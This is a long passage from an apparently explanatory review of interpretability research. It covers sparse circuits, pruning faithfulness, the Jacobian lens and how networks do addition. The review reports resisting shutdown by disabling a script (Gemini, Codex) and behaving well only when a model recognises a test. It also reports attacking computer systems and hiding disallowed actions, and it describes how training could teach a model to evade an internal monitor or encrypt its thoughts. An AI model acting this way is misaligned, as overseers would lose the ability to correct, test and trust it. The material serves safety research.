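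Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao also compares them with the indirect-object circuit, whose 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. His team used about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that he considers roughly as complex. However, the team traced only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

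### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, largely because of hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Sparse models can't make good use of the faster units because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

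Within the range tested, widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, though, it was hard to keep the models interpretable. GPT-1, by comparison, had about 117 million weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both the size limit and the computing cost as problems.

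The team therefore hopes to train a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 (2020) and use the motifs found in them to guide what they look for in frontier models. They also suggest explaining only a narrow part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals.

Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting connections. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. They estimate that going from 64 active neurons to 8 without losing performance requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. But a circuit for a single prediction explains much less than one that works for a whole task, and these circuits leave out the attention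 heads.

### New models or explanations of old ones

The most obvious objection is that OpenAI explained networks it built to be explainable, while the networks people want to understand are dense. Gao concedes that this makes the comparison with the indirect-object circuit harder, but guesses that his team can extend the technique to existing models.

The team's first attempt used bridges, small trained networks that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one. The researchers trained the sparse model and its bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type to the value it would have for a single quote, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string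 with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These experiments suggest that the dense model stores the type of quote in a form the bridge can find, but they don't show that it uses the same steps as the sparse model to choose the closing quote. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models do poorly on mostly the same tokens, but that could be because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

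Other researchers have found differences between models' circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to choose steps in simple logical proofs. The groups of connections in the two versions' circuits overlapped little, sometimes close to the level expected by chance. The circuits seemed to share many attention heads, but much of that agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random.

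Making an existing model sparse doesn't avoid the problem either, because this can change its internal computation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the attention in existing models sparser. In GPT-2, this kept part of the original circuits but moved some computation to new pathways. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed weights from an image-classifying transformer and found that its circuits had far fewer weights but just as many nodes.

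A dense network may still contain a sparse one. Anthropic researchers hope to identify interference weights, which are useless connections that exist only because features overlap. Removing them could leave a sparse model that reflects the dense one's real circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse as those made from sparse-autoencoder features. If so, dense models may be less tangled than the case for sparse training assumes.

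### Circuits that pruning can invent

Small circuits can also misrepresent the sparse models they come from. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and a sentence about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning seems to have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

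In another test, the model read sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned the model using only examples with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model wasn't relying on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the pruned circuits relied on it and got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

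Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. His results also don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because he replaced the missing nodes with zeros instead of averages. He suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but using them gave him circuits of about 100 nodes just for choosing a pronoun. Other evidence supports OpenAI's string and bracket circuits. Deleting their nodes badly damaged performance, and the bracket circuit could be used to predict the full model's mistakes. The sixteenfold difference in size is more open to doubt, because it depends on the pruning method.

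One researcher who replied to Drori explained that this can happen because removing many nodes at once lets the optimiser choose combinations whose effects cancel out. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the unneeded nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the adversary removes.

### Scoring zero on the strongest tests

Gao's team would like its circuits to pass causal scrubbing, a test that replaces a network's activations with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is that a neuron registers only whether a variable contains text, then replacing its value with one from any other input where the variable also contains text should make no difference. The model should also still work when nodes that are irrelevant under the explanation take values from random inputs. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits meet the first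 requirement only for some tasks, and that in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest measures, which he takes as a sign that the field has room to measure its progress. He worries more that researchers won't want to write up a result that passes a stricter test, because it may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one. The bracket circuit shows that researchers can understand something about a model even when their techniques score zero on such a strict standard. But Gao's argument starts from an interpretable GPT-1, which nobody has yet.

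A commenter on Gao's essay once hoped that approximate explanations would be good enough, but became less optimistic because of backup heads and heads that push against the right answer. Sparse training hasn't removed this kind of redundancy. In the bracket model, a later layer largely repeated an earlier one's work, and the researchers deleted the repetition and rescaled what remained to get a simpler circuit.

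Most of a sparse model also lies outside the circuits that anyone has traced. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured this automatically. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as that the current word is "import" or "from". The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired no more than 25%. It also had to work reliably on new text.

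About 15% of the nonzero weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled from the OpenAI model passed the test, as did about 10% in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The true share may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning. But a rule that predicts when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does. They want to repeat the test on larger sparse models, ideally ones that carry out several steps, because they can't yet tell whether sparse training generally makes weights interpretable or did so only in these small models.

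## The views that doubt the route from small to large

ARC and Gao disagree about whether people need to be able to read an explanation, but both expect work on small networks to help explain large ones. Some researchers would rather start with the large models that people use, and keep whatever methods help. Others doubt that a large model has any explanation short enough to be useful. These views are separate, since someone who believes short explanations exist might still think looking for them is a poor use of the next few years.

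### Google DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was one of the field's founders. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin writes that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead".

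The team had been disappointed with its own progress and the field's. Sparse autoencoders always left part of a model's activity unexplained, and larger ones kept finding new concepts in what remained. Networks compensate for the loss of a part, as GPT-2's backup heads do, so removing one doesn't cleanly reveal what it did. Models built to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for use at the frontier. Agents are even harder to explain because they choose words partly at random, call outside tools and act over many turns, so the algorithm to explain is much larger than a single pass through the network.

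The team thinks networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Researchers have had some success with the legible part but made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained, or to find a way to limit how much it matters.

The team is also wary of small models, including GPT-2 small, because they are so different from frontier models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It doesn't rule out such projects, but wants a more convincing account of their purpose. It credits several people with making similar points earlier, including Stephen Casper, who has criticised the field for demonstrating its methods on toy problems. The criticism has some merit, because researchers can usually list a few candidate algorithms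 for a toy task in advance, but nobody could do so for writing software. Even so, the small network that learned modular addition used a method its researchers hadn't expected.

### Useful results without full understanding

Google DeepMind's leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that researchers add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a concept. They obtained it by comparing the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the model's recognition of tests weakened and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

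The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts, despite the effort the field had put into them. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

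Sometimes the team doesn't look inside the model. In one investigation, an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and that it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes disabled the script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the agent always complied. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that wording, so confusion may not explain every case.

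The team recommends starting with a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests, and choosing a measurable "proxy task" on current models to stand in for it. For example, researchers might try to discover a goal that somebody else has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team advises trying the simplest methods first and judging complicated ones, including attempts at full reverse-engineering, by whether they do better.

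A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss any deception that the model doesn't announce. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal.

Much of the disagreement with Gao concerns whether future AI will be very different from current systems, as he expects. Google DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's language models, which makes today's frontier models the best available stand-ins for them. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially values results that would help if powerful AI arrives in two to five years.

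One reader objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone before they had them. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. It still thinks most researchers already find such work more appealing than it deserves, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

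### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. According to Lindsey, its main project had been to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to produce complete accounts of a model's mechanisms, and was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text.

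The team also had more urgent work because of recent models. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know why. Written reasoning, which had been enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, was becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

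Lindsey works less systematically than Google DeepMind recommends. His team may explore a question for weeks and use a practical task only to check what it has found. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use.

One of Anthropic's newer tools describes a model's activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, produces only a list of words, but its calculation is simple enough to follow in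 full.

### What the Jacobian lens computes

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens to identify words a model is disposed to output, including words it never outputs. They developed it mainly on Sonnet 4.5.

Let h be the residual stream, the running total that the layers add to, at one layer and one position in a text. If researchers nudge h slightly, the final layer's activations also change slightly, both at that position and at later ones. For small nudges, the change is proportional to the nudge. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these matrices at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged them, giving one matrix for each layer:

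J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ change in h)

They took an average because an activation may push a model towards a word for reasons peculiar to one text. What remains after averaging should be its general tendency to make the model say that word, now or later. To read an activation, they calculate:

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm step rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens in effect replaces the remaining layers with a single multiplication by J. Researchers then read the tokens with the highest scores. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats activations from the middle of the network as if they were in the final layer's format. It gives similar results in the last few layers but works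 poorly in earlier ones.

Researchers can use the lens without first understanding a smaller network or knowing what features the model has. But it works only if a straight-line approximation, averaged over many texts, captures something useful about a very complicated calculation, so they had to test this.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens has a direction for each token. To test whether the model was using "spider", they measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

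On 50 questions of this kind, the edit made the answer for the swapped-in concept the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts, such as the animals, typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had the answer. If the "spider" direction had simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

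The lens describes only a small part of a model's activity, but that part has a large effect on the model's answers to these questions. Gurnee and colleagues made a second set of representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part that lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from returning to the lens directions in later layers.

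Other edits were less reliable. The researchers tested whether replacing France with China, for example, would make the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Of 192 such edits across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The edits worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The lens also misses some of the information a model uses. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was working with a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters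 in a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this division to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small share of activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. The lens can be useful whether or not the comparison holds. For instance, in a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction for a wider audience, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't limited to Claude.

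The lens reads out only single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the network its output is mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text spoil the average. They group similar activations, calculate a separate matrix for each group and give little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. The resulting lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the original lens an imperfect approximation that could become a standard tool for auditors. The reviewer wouldn't be surprised if the lens failed to help in a particular investigation, but thinks basically no existing technique could guarantee help.

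Gao would want more than this from an explanation. The lens shows that the model used "spider" as a step, but not how it got from webs to the spider or from the spider to eight legs. Google DeepMind's standard requires only that knowing about the step helps somebody do something useful.

### No explanation short enough

The pragmatic view leaves open whether full understanding is possible. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that a person can't fully understand a large model.

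The commenter's first reason is that a large model contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose each weight in a trillion-weight model contains just one bit of information, and human concepts let us explain the model in a thousandth of the space. The explanation would still take a billion bits, or about 200,000 pages at 10 bits a word and 500 words a page.

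Perhaps nobody has to know all of it at once, and a person could look up the relevant parts for each question, as an engineer consults the manual for one section of an aircraft. The commenter replies that a perfect answer would still depend on the entire model, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. This matters most for the questions that safety researchers care about. Finding one mechanism for sabotage is enough to show that an agent can sabotage its user, but to show that it never will, someone has to rule out every such mechanism, including those in parts of the network that seem to be about something else.

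The commenter also doubts approximate answers, because parts of a network compensate for or oppose one another. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the right word, and a backup head adds 2 points only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1 point, so a researcher might conclude that it had contributed 1 point instead of 3. If another head subtracts 2 points, leaving it out of the explanation makes the model seem to favour the right word more strongly than it does. Researchers can correct a few errors like these by hand in a circuit of 26 heads, but in a large agent they would not know how many were left.

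The commenter adds that people who settle for approximate answers are already close to the pragmatic position. The commenter doesn't want ambitious research to stop, because it might produce new tools and its results may be more likely to apply to very different future systems, but objects to promoting a probably impossible goal on the grounds that achieving it would be so valuable.

Another commenter, a mathematician, suggests that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on each small region of its data without ever finding an explanation that covers all the regions. That would make agents hard to explain, because their own actions can take them into regions that nobody has studied.

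In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise trying to understand AI models by building up from small parts. They compare the models with other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in a model's representations and work downwards. The Jacobian lens is similar in that it finds concepts without first tracing the circuits that produce them. But a weather forecast can be useful if it is usually right, whereas a safety researcher may be looking for something an agent does once in a million tasks.

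### What the doubters may have missed

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the claim that better models must be harder to explain. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. Current methods may be inadequate, but he takes that as a reason to look for better ones. This is a good argument for continuing the research, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short. Biologists have learned an enormous amount about cells and still can't rule out every way one might go wrong.

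Cammarata gives the optimists some newer evidence. The last layer of one image network had once seemed hopelessly tangled, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, the 200,000 pages might be readable, but someone would still have to work out how the neurons behave together.

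The commenter's argument is a much stronger objection to Gao's goal than to ARC's, because ARC's explanations are for a computer to use. ARC's difficulty is how much computation it takes to find them, which is a question for complexity theory as well as for experiments.

Potts shares some of the doubters' impatience. He wants researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method they hope somebody else will use. In August 2025 he couldn't name a convincing case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, OpenAI didn't trace any circuit to do this. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came soon afterwards and is closer to what he wanted, though it didn't involve tracing a circuit either.

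If his reputation depended on judging whether a model was safe, Potts would rely first on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

### When training works against the tools

Practical methods based on a model's internals may fail for a similar reason. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that many pragmatic approaches "will definitely break at some point" and that their users are hoping they last long enough. A commenter who agrees with him explains how they might break. Many safety methods involve finding a sign of bad behaviour and then trying to remove that sign. If training rewards a model for not setting off a detector, the model can earn the reward by stopping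 the behaviour or by continuing it in a way the detector misses.

The Jacobian lens could be vulnerable to this. Suppose developers penalised a model whenever "secretly" appeared in the lens. The model might become more honest, or training might move the same information into activity that the lens doesn't read. The line-breaking test shows that information can affect a model's output without appearing in the lens, even when nobody has trained the model to hide it. However, Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppressing the lens's contents made models struggle with complex internal reasoning. Hiding a complicated plan might therefore make a model worse at carrying it out, unless further training taught it another way to reason.

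Developers can reduce the pressure on models to avoid a detector by using it only to choose between training methods, never in the training itself. The commenter expects this to slow the problem but not remove it, because choosing the method that sets off the fewest alarms still favours models that avoid the detector. Another commenter thinks the worst case is an AI that encrypts its own thoughts, leaving nothing to oversee. That would defeat many ambitious methods too, so ARC wants its explainer to track the whole training run.

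The case for ambitious research is that it might hold up better under the same pressure, because developers who understood why a model misbehaved could correct the cause instead of training away the symptom. The research would have to succeed in time to help, which the commenter thinks is plausible if powerful AI is more than a few years away and AI systems can do much of the work. By that standard, an approach is promising if it could succeed after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour. Google DeepMind's team would be reluctant to wait that long without practical results along the way.

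## Do large networks compute the way small ones do?

Addition is a good task for comparing small networks with large ones because researchers have analyzed how both do it. If a language model adds the way a tiny transformer does, that supports Gao's hope that small models can guide work on larger ones. Even if it adds differently, studying the small network may have helped researchers learn what to look for.

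### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it learned to treat addition as rotation after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

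The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Seven steps make a full turn, so each step is about 51.4°. The number 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°.
3. Give each possible answer a score, the cosine of the gap between its own angle and the total. The number 2 sits at 102.9°, so it scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score below zero.

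Wrapping around needs no separate step, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't simply add angles. It uses a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

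There is a similar rule for sines. The attention heads and neurons carry out the multiplications approximately.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish reliably from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles at once, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. An answer that is one too high scores 0.71 on the first circle but less than zero on the other four, so its total is about −2 if the circles count equally.

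Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single circle, and that five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five circles seriously hurt the network's performance. Removing everything else from the output reduced the network's error by 70%, so the leftover activity was apparently noise.

Nanda and colleagues also saw the method form during training. The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it improved abruptly. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circle-based method gradually took over from memorised answers, while the error on new pairs hardly changed. The abrupt improvement came when training removed the remaining memorised answers. The researchers warned that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work, and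 that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that they learned different methods. Some used the circle method above, which had looked like the natural solution and which the paper calls the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

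A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies towards 8, opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, instead of multiplication.

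The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

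The two methods predict different scores for an answer c, where w is the angle of one step:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a Pizza network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in one network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores on each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

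Zhong and colleagues could push networks towards one method or the other by changing how much the attention heads were allowed to vary. Freer attention favoured the Clock, probably because attention makes multiplication easier. Across all the runs, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had clearly circular representations, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left unexplained. Their test for a circle was strict and they had varied the attention on purpose, so ordinary training would produce different shares. Still, the best-understood methods became uncommon once the networks had a few more layers.

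Two later papers found more similarities between such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both follow a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responded to numbers about 3.93 apart, which gives something like a remainder after division by 4. Together, several such groups identify the answer. After the researchers relabelled the numbers, neurons that had looked different looked the same.

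*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) does something similar for multiplication modulo 113. Earlier work had suggested that this was a different and messier computation, but it looked messy because the analysis searched for the wrong waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and get 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 12 − 7 = 5. Numbering the inputs by their exponents showed that the network was using the circle method for addition.

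Whether two networks share an algorithm depends partly on how abstractly we describe the algorithm. Clock and Pizza are the same at the level of the Chinese remainder theorem. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we need to know which of the two it uses.

### Rival explanations of shuffling cards

Researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network does. Suppose a network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the one shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. The 120 possible shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, as do the numbers modulo 113.

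In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation of the circle method. They argued that networks learn to represent each shuffle as a grid of numbers, and to multiply two shuffles' grids to get the grid for the combined shuffle. They took their results as mixed evidence for the universality hypothesis, because the networks shared this general method but used different grids.

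Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and came to a different conclusion, arguing that neurons work by elimination. Each neuron corresponds to one class of shuffles, such as all those that move the second card to the fourth place. The neuron's two inputs cancel out if the combined shuffle belongs to that class; otherwise, the neuron raises the scores of shuffles outside it.

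Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were true but incomplete for every network they examined. In a typical circuit, the neurons represent the five cards as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a shuffle rearranges the points. The circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of points, or 25. The number of neurons also explained why networks learned one kind of grid more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled earlier researchers. The less common kind needs ten points, and therefore 100 neurons.

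To compare the explanations, they trained 100 networks on the five-card task and, like Gross and colleagues, turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair of shuffles | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Elimination by classes | 0% | Not given |
| Five-point circuits | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

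Wu and colleagues couldn't turn the account based on multiplying grids into a useful guarantee either, because it left out how the neurons do the multiplying. The 50.4% is an average over two groups of networks. The five-point explanation guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half the networks and nothing for the rest. When the researchers looked inside the second group, they found that many of those networks really did depart from the explanation, for example because some of the 25 neurons were missing.

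Ablation had not revealed any of this. Stander and colleagues' ablation results were consistent with their account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the ablations on a network they knew could not be using elimination by classes. A low guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since the program may be more pessimistic than necessary. But if ablation can seem to support a wrong account of a network with one hidden layer, ablation evidence from language models deserves some caution.

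### What language models do with 36 + 59

Language models learn ordinary addition, where the size of the total matters as well as its last digits. There are at least three accounts of how they do it.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark used sums of two numbers below 100 to look for circles in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line that tracks the number's size. When they replaced real activations with ones calculated from a fitted helix, the models could still do much of their addition. They concluded that the models use a version of the Clock to turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they did not work out exactly how the neurons do the trigonometry.

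*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), focuses on individual neurons in several models of the same kind, including Llama 3 8B. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For instance, one might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when one of the inputs has a certain last digit. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and contrast it with both a single general algorithm and memorised answers.

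In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a set of features to stand in for the model's neurons, then followed the connections between those features. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

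These accounts all involve a part that repeats with the last digit and a part that tracks size. A neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it could equally be responding to one position on a helix's ten-step circle. Claude's last-digit path could also be doing this.

The three teams disagree about whether models use a single method. If a model rotates one number by another, the same few operations should work for any pair. If it uses a bag of heuristics, its accuracy depends on whether enough rules cover the pair, so mistakes could be scattered. The teams also used different tools. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a shape they had chosen in advance, Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by types of rule, and Lindsey's team traced features in a stand-in for the model. Given the findings on the card-shuffling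 networks, it would not be surprising if all three accounts were true but incomplete.

For Gao's purposes the result is fairly encouraging. Researchers who knew about the circles in tiny networks had good reason to look for them in large ones, and found them. But the small network's explanation applied only partly to the large one, and nobody could have worked out from modular arithmetic that Claude would estimate the size of the answer along a separate path.

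### Induction heads

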